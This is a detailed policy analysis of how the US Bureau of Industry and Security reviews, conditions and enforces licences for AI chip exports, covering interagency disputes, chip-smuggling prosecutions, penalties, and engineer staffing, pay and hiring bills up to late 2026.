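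The Operating Committee is the best place to settle a technical question. The Joint Chiefs of Staff and the CIA send non-voting members, and the applicant can appear in person at an open session. If Defense argues that the Malaysian site is part of a larger cluster, the company's engineers can bring a network diagram and answer questions. More senior officials have less time and depend on briefings, so they need the technical answer before they can decide how much risk to accept.

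Commerce also has the most power at this first stage, because its appointee decides alone after hearing the others. On the two higher bodies, Commerce has one vote in four. But to appeal to them, a department needs a Senate-confirmed official, or someone acting in such a post, to submit a written request giving the legal basis for the appeal, which is more trouble than most disagreements over a single shipment are worth.

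The right to vote also matters little if a case never reaches a vote. A dispute in November 2026 suggests this risk, although it concerned a blacklisting, which goes through a different committee. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that Treasury, State and Defense had for months favoured restricting Megaspeed, a data-centre company based in Singapore, and blamed Commerce for the failure to do so, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Bessent Blames Lutnick's Commerce Department For Not Restricting Nvidia Chip Exports* (2026). This is Bessent's account, given while he was defending Treasury in a public quarrel.

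### Conditions on an approval

Many disagreements end in a compromise, with BIS approving the sale subject to conditions. For the Malaysian servers, the conditions might cap the number of chips the Shanghai customer can use, forbid the operator from moving the machines, and require it to keep usage records and admit inspectors. Reviewers need technical knowledge to choose verifiable conditions. The software that assigns jobs to chips can log how many each customer used, so an inspector could verify a cap, provided the logs are genuine. A ban on military research is much harder to verify, because training a model for military planning puts much the same load on the hardware as training one for customer service.

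The reviewing departments told GAO that BIS had not consulted them before removing conditions they had recommended. Defense identified seven licences from which it said BIS had dropped conditions that the Operating Committee had already agreed on. The licences were for end users in China, India, Singapore, Ukraine and elsewhere. Defense officials discovered the changes by chance when they looked up the old licences as precedents for new applications.

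BIS said it had eventually imposed conditions on two of the seven licences. It acknowledged removing conditions from the other five, citing a 2014 memorandum on standard licence terms. In three cases the removed conditions repeated assurances the exporter had already given, and in the other two they concerned items or uses outside the transaction. Defense answered that the memorandum did not allow BIS to act alone and was outdated and confusing.

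BIS's explanation is plausible, since a licence covers only the transaction described in the application. But repeating an assurance as a condition has some value, because it is easier to prove that a company broke an explicit condition than that it lied when it applied. BIS should have asked the departments that had negotiated each condition, whatever its merits.

In 2023 BIS agreed that if a condition conflicted with the memorandum, it would send the condition to the dispute process instead of deleting it. GAO noted that this might not solve the problem, because in Defense's seven cases BIS had removed the conditions after that process ended. GAO recommended consultation before any change, new written guidance, and shared access to the information on each application. Commerce agreed with all the recommendations but told GAO in December 2025 that it did not plan to respond further, and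 they remain open.

### Review by the Under Secretary

Under the published procedure, the Under Secretary has no defined part in an application unless the applicant appeals. In practice, Kessler has insisted on being able to review and veto nearly every licence, according to several people quoted anonymously in *AI Chip Export Drive Stalls Inside Commerce Department*, an April 2026 Bloomberg article carried by TTNews. They said he has an IT system that lets him block any licence, and that he tells companies that complain about delays to just call him to get a licence approved. Several people also said Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick often demands the final word. Earlier under secretaries rarely intervened in individual cases.

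Commerce declined to comment. A person familiar with the bureau's operations told Bloomberg that the account of Lutnick's involvement was false, and that the administration had taken more control of the bureau's work without causing a backlog. Kush Desai, a White House spokesman, defended a "nimble and hands-on approach" and said that the days of "lackadaisically rubberstamping" such decisions were over. These responses don't contradict the claim that Kessler can veto licences, and Desai's fits it fairly well. Senior review seems to have begun before Kessler took office. Export Compliance Daily (2025) reported that political appointees were examining licences in early 2025 without telling industry what they were looking for.

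There are good reasons for senior officials to review some applications. A sale of tens of thousands of AI chips can affect relations with several governments, and a licensing officer may not know about a pending negotiation or a sensitive piece of intelligence. A Senate-confirmed official should also answer for a decision of that size. Nikakhtar praised Kessler for replacing the country-wide caps planned under Biden with what she called more stringent, confidential terms for individual cases, as in the agreements with Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates.

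These reasons apply to only some licences. BIS handles more than a hundred a day, many of them routine. At five minutes each, a hundred would take Kessler more than eight hours, and five minutes is not enough to check whether two data centres share a network. He must either approve most of them with little scrutiny or delay them. TTNews and others have reported much longer waits since 2025, though the causes are in dispute.

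The veto also weakens the rest of the procedure. Other departments can appeal against a decision, but they have nothing to appeal against while an application is waiting for Kessler. If he blocks a licence and the company appeals, the appeal goes to him under the regulations. Companies that can reach him by telephone have an advantage, and what they tell him may never appear in the file that Defense, Energy and State see. Publishing the factors for licensing officers, as McCaul proposes, would not necessarily constrain an Under Secretary who can overrule those officers.

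A better arrangement would reserve senior review for applications that exceed a certain amount of computing power or raise a new policy question. The committees already work roughly this way, because only contested cases reach them. Elizabeth Warren (2026), the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, asked Lutnick and Kessler in July 2026 whether the committees still meet regularly. She also asked whether, and in what circumstances, Kessler was personally reviewing applications.

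An audit could establish much of this. According to the House Foreign Affairs Committee Democrats, a bipartisan bill by Representatives Gregory Meeks and Darrell Issa would direct BIS to decide applications within 90 days and have the Comptroller General, who heads GAO, audit the review process. If Kessler's IT system records which applications he opened, how long he kept them and which he blocked, auditors would not have to rely on anonymous accounts.

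## How engineers support investigations and prosecutions

Suppose the 64 servers bound for Malaysia turn up a year later in a warehouse in Shenzhen. An Export Enforcement agent can match their serial numbers to the exporter's invoices, trace the shipments and interview the people who arranged them. But moving a server from Malaysia to China breaks American law only if the move needed a licence and nobody had one. The agent can look up whether BIS issued a licence, but usually has to ask an engineer in Export Administration whether the server needed one, because that is a technical question.

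### From lead to penalty

A case may start with a tip to BIS's online portal, a company that reports its own violation, an odd pattern in shipping data or a failed inspection abroad. Outdated software has made such patterns harder to find. *The U.S. Technology Fueling Russia's War in Ukraine* (2024), a report by the Democratic staff of the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, found that BIS's core computer systems dated from 2006. BIS staff could search the licensing database for only one company at a time, and a search for "Inc." could miss a company filed under "Incorporated". The system for agents' case files could not search the text inside documents or accept Excel spreadsheets.

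If the lead looks sound, agents interview witnesses, subpoena records and ask Export Administration for a licence determination. The engineer has to establish what the item was, which controls applied on the day it moved, and whether the destination or any of the parties triggered a licence requirement. Because the controls change, identical shipments on different dates can lead to opposite findings. Nvidia's A800, for example, was outside the chip controls in September 2023 but inside them by December. The engineer also depends on the agent's evidence, since an invoice for "GPU servers" is little use without other records of which chips were inside.

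Without an engineer's determination of whether an item needed a licence, a case tends to stall before agents can get a search warrant. An agent must give a judge probable cause to believe that someone committed a crime, which is difficult if nobody has established that a licence was required. If the engineer finds that no licence was needed, the only charge left may be making a false statement on a shipping form. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Fiscal Year 2026 President's Budget Request*, engineers also explain why a technology is dangerous, which helps agents choose between cases and helps prosecutors bring charges.

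The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can bring an administrative case itself, without having to prove that the company knew it was breaking the rules. Its *Penalties* page gives the maximum fine as $374,474 per violation or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. BIS can also bar the offender from exporting. Criminal cases go to the Justice Department, which has to prove that the defendant acted wilfully. A conviction carries up to 20 years in prison and a fine of up to $1 million per violation.

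Large companies often settle, and the engineer's finding then matters mainly because the company's lawyers have failed to refute it. At a criminal trial, the engineer may have to testify, explaining total processing performance to jurors who have never heard of it and answering a defence lawyer who asks whether anyone tested the chip or just copied the number from a datasheet.

Gregory Dunlap, who ran BIS's Los Angeles field office until May 2025, said in Export Compliance Daily's *Larger BIS Budget Would Mean More Outreach, Enforcement* that most field offices have 10 to 12 agents covering several states, and that they typically have to ask Export Administration in Washington whether an item needs a licence. He hoped that BIS would put technical experts inside Export Enforcement, which would "move investigations more quickly". The budget requests for 2026 and 2027 both put the new engineers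 in Export Administration, so agents would still have to wait for another unit's answer. Dunlap did not say how long a licence determination usually takes, and complicated cases last years for other reasons too.

### How many agents share an engineer

In its 2026 request, BIS said that 33 technical staff were handling licence determinations for about 150 criminal investigators. It called this a ratio of 1:5, though it is nearer 1:4.5. It asked for 193 more agents and "a minimum of 19 technical staff" to keep the ratio similar. The arithmetic doesn't support that:

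| Staffing | Technical staff | Agents | Agents per technical employee |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before the 2026 request | 33 | 150 | 4.5 |
| With the 2026 request | 52 | 343 | 6.6 |
| With the 2027 request alone | 71 | 440 | 6.2 |
| With both requests | 90 | 633 | 7.0 |

Keeping the original ratio of technical staff to agents would have taken about 75 technical staff for 343 agents, 42 more than BIS had. At the rounded ratio of one to five, BIS would have needed 36 more. With 19 more, each technical employee would have served about 45 per cent more agents than before.

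BIS could have made a better argument for the 19 technical posts by citing the number of cases per technical employee. It expected the new agents to reduce the average load from 23 cases each to between 6 and 10. At 10 each, 343 agents would have 3,430 cases, about the same as the 3,450 that 150 agents have at 23 each, and the number of cases per technical employee would fall from about 105 to 66. But BIS justified the 19 posts by predicting "a significantly increased number of enforcement actions", and agents with fewer cases should finish them sooner and start new ones. The engineers would therefore get more requests each year even if the number of open cases never rose.

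The figure of 33 also overstates how many people can help with an AI chip, because BIS's definition of technical staff includes chemists and biologists, and Export Administration's engineers review licence applications as well.

BIS asked for 290 more agents and 38 specialised engineers for fiscal 2027, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS Looks to Significantly Expand Enforcement in FY 2027*. That is one engineer for every 7.6 new agents, compared with one for every 10 in the previous request, but still well below the existing ratio of engineers to agents. The staffing level these posts would add to is uncertain because Congress seems to have funded only part of the 2026 request. *FY27 BIS Budget* (Kessler, 2026) put the enforcement unit at 299 posts, while BIS had wanted 473. From any plausible starting level, though, each engineer would support more agents than in 2025.

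Agents at the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) have heavy caseloads. The bureau's 2026 request to Congress gives their average load as 26 cases and 19 leads in one place and 23 cases in another, without explaining the difference. It compares this with 6 to 10 cases for agents doing similar work at the FBI and at Homeland Security Investigations, which investigates smuggling. Dunlap said that many BIS agents might have 30 cases at a time, including some that other agencies lead. The comparison comes from a budget request, and the three agencies may not count cases in the same way, but even the lowest BIS figure is more than twice the highest figure for the other two agencies.

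### What an inspector can establish abroad

BIS posts export control officers overseas to do end-use checks, which are visits to the companies that buy American goods. It had 12 officers when it wrote its 2026 request and 25 by July 2026, when Kessler asked Congress to fund 65.

BIS officials told the Senate investigators that a visiting officer checks whether the buyer is a real business, whether it received the goods, and whether it has used them or sent them elsewhere. BIS then grades the visit favourable, unfavourable or unverified. About a quarter of visits are graded unfavourable or unverified. A bad result can put the buyer on an internal watch list for future licence applications or on a public blacklist, and agents in the United States may visit the exporter to find out what it knew.

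BIS completed about 1,440 checks in 60 countries in fiscal 2024. In countries that no officer covers, two agents fly in and do 25 to 30 checks in a week, which leaves roughly an hour and a half for each, including travel. When the Senate investigators reported, BIS could visit such countries only every two or three years.

An hour and a half may be enough to verify a crate of sensors, but not a data centre. At the Malaysian site, an officer could count 64 servers and compare their serial numbers with the invoices. Labels are weak evidence on their own, so the officer should also ask the operator to switch on the servers and have each one list its chips. The electricity meter is a useful cross-check. These checks show only that the chips were there on the day of the visit.

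In March 2026, the Justice Department's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology* announced federal charges in New York against a co-founder of an American server manufacturer, a manager in its Taiwan office and a broker. Prosecutors allege that a company in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion of servers at the defendants' direction in 2024 and 2025, and that many went on to China, including at least $510 million worth in a few weeks of spring 2025. The defendants allegedly showed non-working replicas to the manufacturer's auditors and staged some of them again for a Commerce Department inspection.

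The inspectors' technical question was whether the boxes in the warehouse were working servers with the chips listed on the invoice. An engineer would probably have settled this by asking to see a few of them run. The announcement does not say how far the inspection got or whether the replicas fooled anyone from the Commerce Department, and the defendants are presumed innocent.

Prosecutors added a Chinese executive to the case on 8 December 2026, according to The Korea Times' *US indicts three on smuggling Nvidia chips to China* (2026). They allege that the executive used front companies to hide orders for customers in China and for Megaspeed, the Singapore company that Bessent had accused Commerce of failing to restrict.

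Officers can find out even less about remote use. The chips in Malaysia look the same whether the person using them is in Kuala Lumpur or Shanghai, and a meter shows that they are in use but not who is using them. To apply the 12 million TPP threshold, an officer would need customer contracts, bills and usage logs, all kept by the operator and possibly covering linked sites in several countries. An engineer could check these records for inconsistencies, such as logged hours that don't fit the electricity bill, but this is closer to auditing than to inspecting a site.

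The Chip Security Act, a bill proposed in 2025, would require advanced chips to have a way of verifying their location. Dunlap thought that companies weren't ready and that false alarms would waste investigators' time. Location checks would help most with servers that disappear after delivery, but they wouldn't help with people who use the chips remotely.

### Other smuggling cases

In one of several other AI hardware cases, prosecutors in Georgia charged three men with conspiring to send servers to China through Thailand. According to The Washington Times (2026), one of the three allegedly ordered 750 servers for about $170 million in October 2023, 600 of which contained controlled chips, and signed a certification about advanced computing items. Someone had to identify which servers contained those chips. BIS published its new chip thresholds that same month, so the engineer also has to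 check which version of the rule applied to each act.

Testifying to Congress as head of Export Enforcement, Peters (2026) pointed to further chip-smuggling arrests and indictments in Texas and Florida (*Strengthening Export Control Enforcement*). Federal authorities also arrested the owner of a California technology company accused of smuggling more than $300 million of servers to China, according to Law360's *Feds Claim Calif. Man Smuggled $300M In Servers To China*.

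Classification is probably the easy part when the chips are Nvidia's best. The recent cases against established companies raised harder questions.

### Where a machine was made, and who was using it

Applied Materials, a California company, makes ion implanters, which fire charged atoms into silicon wafers to change how they conduct electricity. It had been selling them to SMIC, China's leading chip foundry, without needing a licence. In September 2020, BIS told the company by letter that it now needed one, and in December it put SMIC on the Entity List. From then on, every item subject to the EAR needed a licence to go to SMIC, however ordinary its specifications, so the case depended on whether the machines still counted as American.

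According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Order Relating to Applied Materials Inc. and Applied Materials Korea*, the company then partly built each machine in Massachusetts and shipped the half-finished modules and remaining parts to South Korea, where workers completed and tested them before sending them to SMIC. Its trade compliance staff believed that the work in South Korea made the machines Korean. They relied on "substantial transformation", a test from customs law, and drew up a checklist that gave a lot of weight to hours of labour. If a shipment passed, they overrode their own software's block on sales to SMIC.

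BIS replied that the EAR contain no such test. Its investigators traced the parts and found that nearly all had left the Massachusetts plant to fill SMIC's orders. One type of module received no work in South Korea and was only stored there. BIS concluded that the machines had remained American. The rule that exempts foreign goods with a small share of American content therefore did not apply.

The company admitted 56 violations, two of them attempts, involving about $126 million of equipment. It agreed in February 2026 to pay $252.5 million, the most the law allowed. One attempt was in November 2020, before SMIC was on the Entity List, so the charge for it was based only on the letter.

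BIS's conclusion is convincing on these facts, but no court tested it because the company settled. BIS relied on the fact that "little or no" content had come from outside the United States, and did not say how much would have made a difference. The order therefore leaves unclear whether the same conclusion would apply to a manufacturer that starts a machine in America and buys a third of its parts in Asia. The law firm ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Imposes Record Penalty on Applied Materials* also says that the order raises significant questions about goods assembled abroad.

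Cadence Design Systems, which sells software and hardware for designing chips, admitted in July 2025 that it had supplied about $45 million of these products to a customer called Central South CAD Center, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *News and Updates*. The customer's name was an alias for the National University of Defense Technology, a Chinese military university on the Entity List that develops supercomputers. Evidence that the university was using the tools included Cadence equipment on its campus and staff it shared with Central South CAD Center. Engineers could classify the tools and explain how a supercomputer designer would use them, but agents could establish most of the rest from personnel and sales records.

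Cadence paid BIS a $95 million penalty and agreed with the Justice Department to forfeit another $45 million. It also pleaded guilty to a criminal charge (Carlson 2025, *From Peanuts to Elephant-Sized Penalties*).

In June 2026, the German company Bosch agreed to a $36 million penalty for selling sensors and car software to Huawei. Bosch made these products outside the United States, and they fell under the EAR only because of the foreign direct product rule, so BIS had to establish how Bosch had made them. That takes someone who knows how a factory makes a sensor and which machines it uses, because an inspector could not tell by examining the sensor. Bosch had reported itself, which presumably made the work easier.

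### Fines and the Senate investigators' findings

Kessler told Congress that BIS's penalties rose from $16 million in 2024 to $324 million in 2025, and that by July 2026 it had imposed twice as much in administrative penalties as in all of 2025. Peters, using a different count, reported $192 million in criminal and administrative penalties, $81 million in criminal forfeitures and $5 million in restitution for fiscal 2025, compared with $87 million in funding for Export Enforcement.

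Penalties have clearly risen, but annual totals are a poor measure of enforcement because a few big cases dominate them. The Applied Materials penalty alone was larger than all the penalties Peters counted for fiscal 2025. Kessler also compared 2025 with an unusually low year. In 2023, BIS had fined the disk-drive maker Seagate $300 million, nearly as much as BIS's total for 2025. The conduct in the Cadence and Applied Materials cases ended in 2021 and 2022, so recent fines are weak evidence of whether companies are obeying the current chip rules.

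For the same reason, it is risky to rely on Lutnick's argument, reported in Roll Call's *Lutnick urges boost for trade enforcement at BIS* (2026), that new agents will pay for themselves. BIS says that each agent has brought in an average of $3.3 million a year since 2012, but that average includes the Seagate case and a $1.19 billion case against the Chinese telecoms company ZTE in 2018. In fiscal 2024, BIS reported about $11.5 million in civil penalties and criminal fines, which is less than $80,000 per agent.

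The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations blamed both Congress and BIS for weak enforcement of semiconductor controls. Congress had kept the budget for core export control work roughly flat since 2010, adjusted for inflation, while the number of licence applications doubled between 2012 and 2023. As a result, BIS did few end-use checks. Four American chipmakers' combined exports to Armenia, a known route to Russia, were nearly 12 times higher in 2023 than in 2021, yet BIS did only five Russia-related checks there in fiscal 2022 and 2023, and none in neighbouring Georgia.

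The investigators also criticised BIS for failing to use powers it already had. It did not specify what chip companies' compliance programmes must contain, and it reviewed only four of them between the start of fiscal 2022 and May 2024. BIS answered that voluntary cooperation worked better than a single rule for manufacturers and distributors with very different businesses. That is a reasonable argument against a detailed rule, but it does not explain why BIS reviewed so few programmes. The investigators overstated their case when they said BIS had not imposed significant fines, since it had penalised Seagate 20 months earlier.

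BIS told the investigators that it had never charged a company with a knowing violation on the basis that the company was aware of a high probability of a violation. But in July 2025 it used this standard against the chip supplier Alpha and Omega Semiconductor and then against Cadence. A company that ignores warning signs is now at greater risk, particularly where the rule itself is unclear.

Peters wants Congress to raise the maximum fines. Higher fines would also affect Export Administration's engineers, because a company facing a larger penalty has more reason to hire its own experts and dispute the licence determination.

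## Recruiting and paying technical staff

BIS needs engineers to defend its licence determinations, but a chip company that wants to dispute one can hire the same kind of engineer and can usually pay more. Civil-service rules limit what BIS can offer, which candidates it can consider and how quickly it can hire.

### A vacancy notice from May 2026

Each federal job has a four-digit series number for the occupation and a grade for seniority. Most professional staff are on the General Schedule (GS), which has 15 grades, each with ten pay steps. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Computer Engineer (Cybersecurity) Job in Washington, DC* (2026) advertised two posts in series 0854, computer engineering, at GS-12 or GS-13, with a salary between $102,415 and $158,322. The posts appear to have been for screening foreign technology in American networks rather than for chip licensing, since the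 duties include assessing vulnerabilities in telecommunications and internet-connected products. A chip specialist would more likely fall in series 0855, electronics engineering, which is on the same pay scale.

Applicants had to be American citizens able to get a Top Secret clearance with access to compartmented intelligence. They also needed an engineering degree or an accepted substitute. For example, someone with a computer science degree could qualify with at least a year of engineering work under professional supervision. GS-13 applicants needed a further year of complex technical evaluation "in support of regulatory or national security determinations". Experience outside government counted, but an engineer who had spent ten years designing processors and had never written an assessment for a regulator might have struggled to show that they met this requirement.

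BIS accepted applications for one week, and only from current federal employees and people who had lost federal jobs. An engineer at Nvidia could not have applied through this notice, though BIS may have run a parallel one for the public, as agencies often do. BIS used "direct-hire authority", which lets an agency skip the usual scoring of candidates and the preference for veterans.

Direct hire shortens only part of the wait. The Office of Personnel Management reports that federal agencies took about 100 days on average to fill a job in fiscal 2023, against a target of 80. Top Secret investigations have recently taken around eight months. The two processes can partly overlap, but an applicant without a clearance may still wait most of a year. Someone who already has one can start much sooner, which probably favours people from the military and its contractors over people who design commercial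 AI chips.

### What the same engineer could earn at Nvidia

Suppose an engineer with about eight years of experience in processor design is choosing between BIS and Nvidia. The federal figures below come from OPM's 2026 pay table for Washington. The Nvidia figures are the base salary range the company commonly listed in its 2025 advertisements for senior hardware engineers in California.

| Post | Annual salary | Compared with GS-13, step 1 |
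| --- | --- | --- |
| GS-12, step 1 | $102,415 | 16% less |
| GS-13, step 1 | $121,785 | – |
| GS-13, step 10 | $158,322 | 30% more |
| Ceiling for any GS post | $197,200 | 62% more |
| Nvidia, bottom of range | $184,000 | 51% more |
| Nvidia, middle of range | $235,750 | 94% more |
| Nvidia, top of range | $287,500 | 136% more |

Moving from step 1 to step 10 normally takes 18 years. BIS can start a well-qualified recruit above step 1 and pay a recruitment bonus of up to a quarter of salary for each year the recruit agrees to stay, up to four years. With the full bonus, a new GS-13 at step 1 would get about $152,000 a year, still $32,000 below the bottom of Nvidia's range. A federal pension and better job security make up some of the difference, and housing costs more near Nvidia's headquarters than in Washington.

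BIS salaries are closer to ordinary market pay than they appear in the table. The median American computer hardware engineer earned about $155,000 in May 2024, near the top of the GS-13 pay range, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. But BIS particularly needs people who understand how the next AI processor will work, and many of them are employed by the companies that pay the most.

The table also leaves out shares, which can be a large part of an engineer's pay at a chip company. Federal employees generally can't work on matters that affect a company whose shares they own, unless the holding is small. The May 2026 notice required a confidential financial disclosure. An Nvidia engineer who joined BIS to work on chips would lose any unvested shares and probably have to sell most of the rest.

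Matt Borman spent more than two decades at BIS and was the senior career official in Export Administration until early 2025. In Export Compliance Daily's *Former Official*, he said that BIS had trouble hiring and keeping people, partly because industry paid better. It attracted recruits with its mission and the chance to meet leaders in industry and government. "You get a lot more responsibility a lot sooner," he said, which appealed to many people, but keeping them was a challenge. Early responsibility may even make staff easier to poach, since exporters' compliance departments want people who have spent a few years deciding chip licences. Borman now works at the law firm Akin. Dozens of career officials, including senior BIS engineers, have left American enforcement agencies since the start of 2025.

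### Where the new posts went

BIS grew considerably between fiscal 2013 and 2024, but the unit that employs most of its engineers did not. These are the funded positions that GAO counted, with the last row of units worked out from the totals:

| Unit | Fiscal 2013 | Fiscal 2024 | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Export Administration | 217 | 218 | +1 |
| Export Enforcement | 171 | 247 | +76 |
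| Office of Information and Communications Technology and Services | 0 | 104 | +104 |
| Management and other | 15 | 16 | +1 |
| Total | 403 | 585 | +182 |

More than half of the growth went to an office that BIS created in 2022 to keep risky foreign technology out of American networks, cars and other products. Almost all of the rest went to enforcement.

Export Administration processed 24,782 licence applications in 2013 and 37,943 in 2023, a rise of 53 per cent. Licence determinations rose by about the same proportion, from 2,222 to 3,411. If the 33 technical staff whom BIS later counted had shared the 2023 determinations equally, each would have made about two a week in addition to reviewing licence applications.

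These totals are a rough guide to how much engineering the unit does. In 2020 BIS took over licensing for certain firearms from the State Department, which added applications unrelated to chips. Requests to classify items fell by a third over the same ten years. But one application for a cluster of AI servers may take longer than dozens of routine ones, and Export Administration also has duties outside export controls. It reviews foreign investments and runs "Section 232" investigations, which examine whether imports threaten national security and can lead to tariffs. In 2025 the imports investigated included copper, timber, lorries and pharmaceuticals.

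At the end of fiscal 2024, 52 of BIS's 585 positions were vacant, or about 9 per cent. GAO found the vacancies spread evenly across the bureau's three main units, which is some evidence that technical posts were not especially hard to fill at the time. But the count does not separate engineers from other staff in Export Administration, so there could still have been a serious shortage of chip specialists.

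### A workforce plan that nobody used

To decide how many engineers it needs, BIS would have to know how long each kind of task takes and how many of each to expect. It tried to estimate this in 2016, in an assessment meant to guide its budgets from fiscal 2018 to 2022. GAO reviewed the budget requests for those years and found no mention of the assessment. BIS could not tell GAO whether anyone had used it after 2017, because the employees who had worked on it had left.

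BIS now plans its staffing one budget at a time. Its officials told GAO that "volatility in the fiscal environment" discouraged them from looking further ahead. That is understandable, since Congress makes its funding decisions late and unpredictably, but a longer-term plan would help BIS decide which posts to fill first when it gets less than it asked for. In March 2024, BIS produced a shorter assessment that called for more enforcement and technical experts. It told GAO that a staffing model supported the numbers, but did not include the model when GAO asked for the underlying analysis.

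Commerce accepted GAO's priority recommendation to make a long-term plan, but declined to respond further in December 2025 and still had nothing to report in May 2026. Congress has therefore had to consider two very large requests for new staff without a published estimate of the work those people would do.

### What BIS asked for and what it got

| Fiscal year | BIS request | House committee | Senate committee | Enacted |
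| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2026 | $303 million | $303 million | $211 million | $235 million |
| 2027 | $450 million | $450 million | $414 million (draft) | No full-year law by early December 2026 |

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) asked for 830 positions for fiscal year 2026, 245 more than it had in 2024 (BIS, *Budget Estimates, Fiscal Year 2026*, 2025). The House committee's bill would have given BIS the full $303 million it requested (Export Compliance Daily, *House Funding Bill Backs Big Budget Boost for BIS*, 2025). The Senate committee's bill would have added $20 million to the $191 million BIS already had (Export Compliance Daily, *Senate Funding Bill Has Smaller Budget Hike for BIS Than House Version*, 2025). The final law, which President Trump signed on 23 January 2026 (House Appropriations Committee, *Advancing American Strength*, 2026), gave BIS $235 million, or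 about 39 per cent of the increase it wanted (Mondaq, *BIS Seeks Significant Funding Increase for FY 2027*).

For fiscal 2027 BIS asked for $450 million and 1,077 positions. Besides the agents and engineers, the request included 57 staff to generate leads and prosecute cases, 40 export control officers abroad and 40 people for the Section 232 programme (Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, 2026). The House Appropriations Committee's bill would provide the full amount (*Fiscal Year 2027 Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill*). The committee approved it by 32 to 28 in May (House Appropriations Committee, *Committee Approves FY27 Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Act*, 2026). A draft that the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) released on 12 November would provide $414.2 million. The two chambers are much closer than they were a year earlier,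 and even the lower figure would give BIS 83 per cent of the increase it requested.

Until Congress passes a full-year law, BIS has to operate on last year's funding. According to the White House's *Congressional Bill H.R. 6500 Signed into Law* (2026), a stopgap law signed on 2 September funds the government until 11 December 2026. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division A* explains that the law continues 2026 funding levels and bars agencies from starting activities that lacked funding in 2026. The law lets some parts of the Commerce Department, such as the Census Bureau and the weather satellite programme, spend faster, but not BIS. BIS therefore began the fiscal year on 1 October without money for the 38 engineers, and a recruit who needs a clearance might not arrive until late in the year.

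It is unclear how many people BIS employs now. Subtracting the requested new posts from 1,077 leaves between 610 and 630 funded positions in fiscal 2026, depending on whether one uses the law firm's breakdown or the figures Kessler gave Congress in July 2026. Enforcement had gained 52 posts since 2024, more than the whole bureau appears to have gained, so the other units probably got nothing from the 2026 increase and may have lost a few posts. Some of the funded positions are vacant, and GAO's figure for the end of fiscal 2024 appears to be the latest published count of vacancies.

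### A bill to hire 25 experts at higher pay

In January 2026, Jefferson Shreve, an Indiana Republican, and Sydney Kamlager-Dove, a California Democrat, introduced H.R. 7003, which addresses pay directly. *BIS STRENGTH Act to Expand Technical Staffing for Export Controls* (Office of Rep. Sydney Kamlager-Dove, 2026) presents the bill as a response to concerns about whether BIS can enforce its controls. At a hearing in June 2025, Kamlager-Dove had supported a larger budget for the bureau but argued that export controls alone would not win the AI race (Axios, *BIS head defends budget hike request*, 2025).

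The U.S. House of Representatives' *BIS STRENGTH Act* (2026) would let the Under Secretary study which kinds of expertise BIS has struggled to find through the civil service, and then appoint people with that expertise without the usual competition. BIS could employ up to 25 of these experts at a time, each for five years, with one more year if national security or foreign policy required it. This hiring authority would closely resemble one that the Defense Department has had since 2003.

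The bill would cap the experts' basic pay at the maximum for senior-level federal specialists, which in 2026 is $209,600, or $228,000 at agencies whose appraisal systems OPM has certified. It would also allow a local supplement, but total compensation could not exceed the Vice President's salary of roughly $290,000. An expert on $209,600 would earn 72 per cent more than a new GS-13 and more than the bottom of Nvidia's pay range, but would not receive shares.

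The Congressional Budget Office's cost estimate, *H.R. 7003, BIS Strategic Talent Recruitment to Enhance National Guardrails* (2026), puts the average cost of each expert at about $390,000 a year, including benefits and operating expenses, and the cost of the bill at $45 million from 2026 to 2031. BIS's 2027 request works out at about $308,000 for each ordinary engineering post, so an expert would cost roughly a quarter more. That seems a modest premium for somebody who could identify another chip like the H20 before BIS publishes a rule. But the bill only authorises the spending, and Congress would still have to appropriate the money.

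The bill would do less to retain staff. BIS could use the new powers only for people from outside the civil service, so it could not give a raise to an engineer who has reviewed chip licences for 15 years and has an offer from industry. That engineer might end up training a newcomer who earns much more. The fixed term is another problem, because many of the experts would presumably expect to return to the industry they had been regulating. The bill also keeps background checks and qualification requirements, so recruits would still have to wait for clearances.

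The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved H.R. 7003 42 to 2 on 22 April 2026. FastDemocracy's *BIS STRENGTH Act* (2026) lists no later action. The House Oversight Committee also has jurisdiction over the bill. CBO had assumed that BIS would start recruiting before the end of September. If the bill does not become law before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

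### Other ways to bring people in

Direct hire is already available, as the May 2026 notice shows. It solves the problem of losing good applicants to delay, but it does not raise the salary, so it helps less when the right people never apply.

Temporary posts have worked for BIS before. Congress gave it about $22 million after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, and BIS used some of this to create 57 temporary positions. Over the next two years it moved people from 56 of them into vacant permanent posts, including 30 in Export Administration, equal to about one in seven of that unit's positions. The temporary jobs let BIS see how people worked before it offered them permanent ones, but it needed both emergency money and vacant permanent posts.

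BIS could also borrow specialists under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, which lets universities, non-profit research organisations and state governments lend staff to federal agencies for up to two years, extendable by two more. The lender can keep paying part of the salary, so a specialist can earn more than the federal pay scale allows. Companies can't take part, so BIS could use the Act to borrow a professor of computer architecture but not an engineer at AMD.

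Fellowships bring in younger people. The American Association for the Advancement of Science places scientists with doctorates in agencies for a year, usually with the option of a second. In December 2025, OPM started a larger programme, the US Tech Force, to recruit about 1,000 technologists for two years at salaries of roughly $150,000 to $200,000. These programmes require little recruiting effort from BIS, but a fellow who takes six months to learn the EAR is then fully useful for only a year or so. Nvidia is among the companies supporting the Tech Force, so BIS would also need to check what its fellows had been promised for after their terms end.

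Contractors can test chips, build databases or analyse shipping records, and they can pay their staff market rates, but federal procurement rules reserve decisions about granting licences and writing rules for government employees. BIS still needs enough engineers of its own to specify the contractors' work and notice errors in it.

### More agents or more engineers

Kessler argues that most of the new money should go to enforcement because agents have heavy caseloads. He told Congress in July 2026 that the unit should be "orders of magnitude larger". The 2027 request would raise its budget from $122 million to $301 million and its positions from 299 to 669. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), an advocacy group, supported the request in a letter to Congress, citing the billions of dollars' worth of AI chips that smugglers have taken to China through shell companies. Another, practical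 argument for hiring agents is that BIS can borrow a chip specialist from another department more easily than it can borrow several hundred investigators who know export law.

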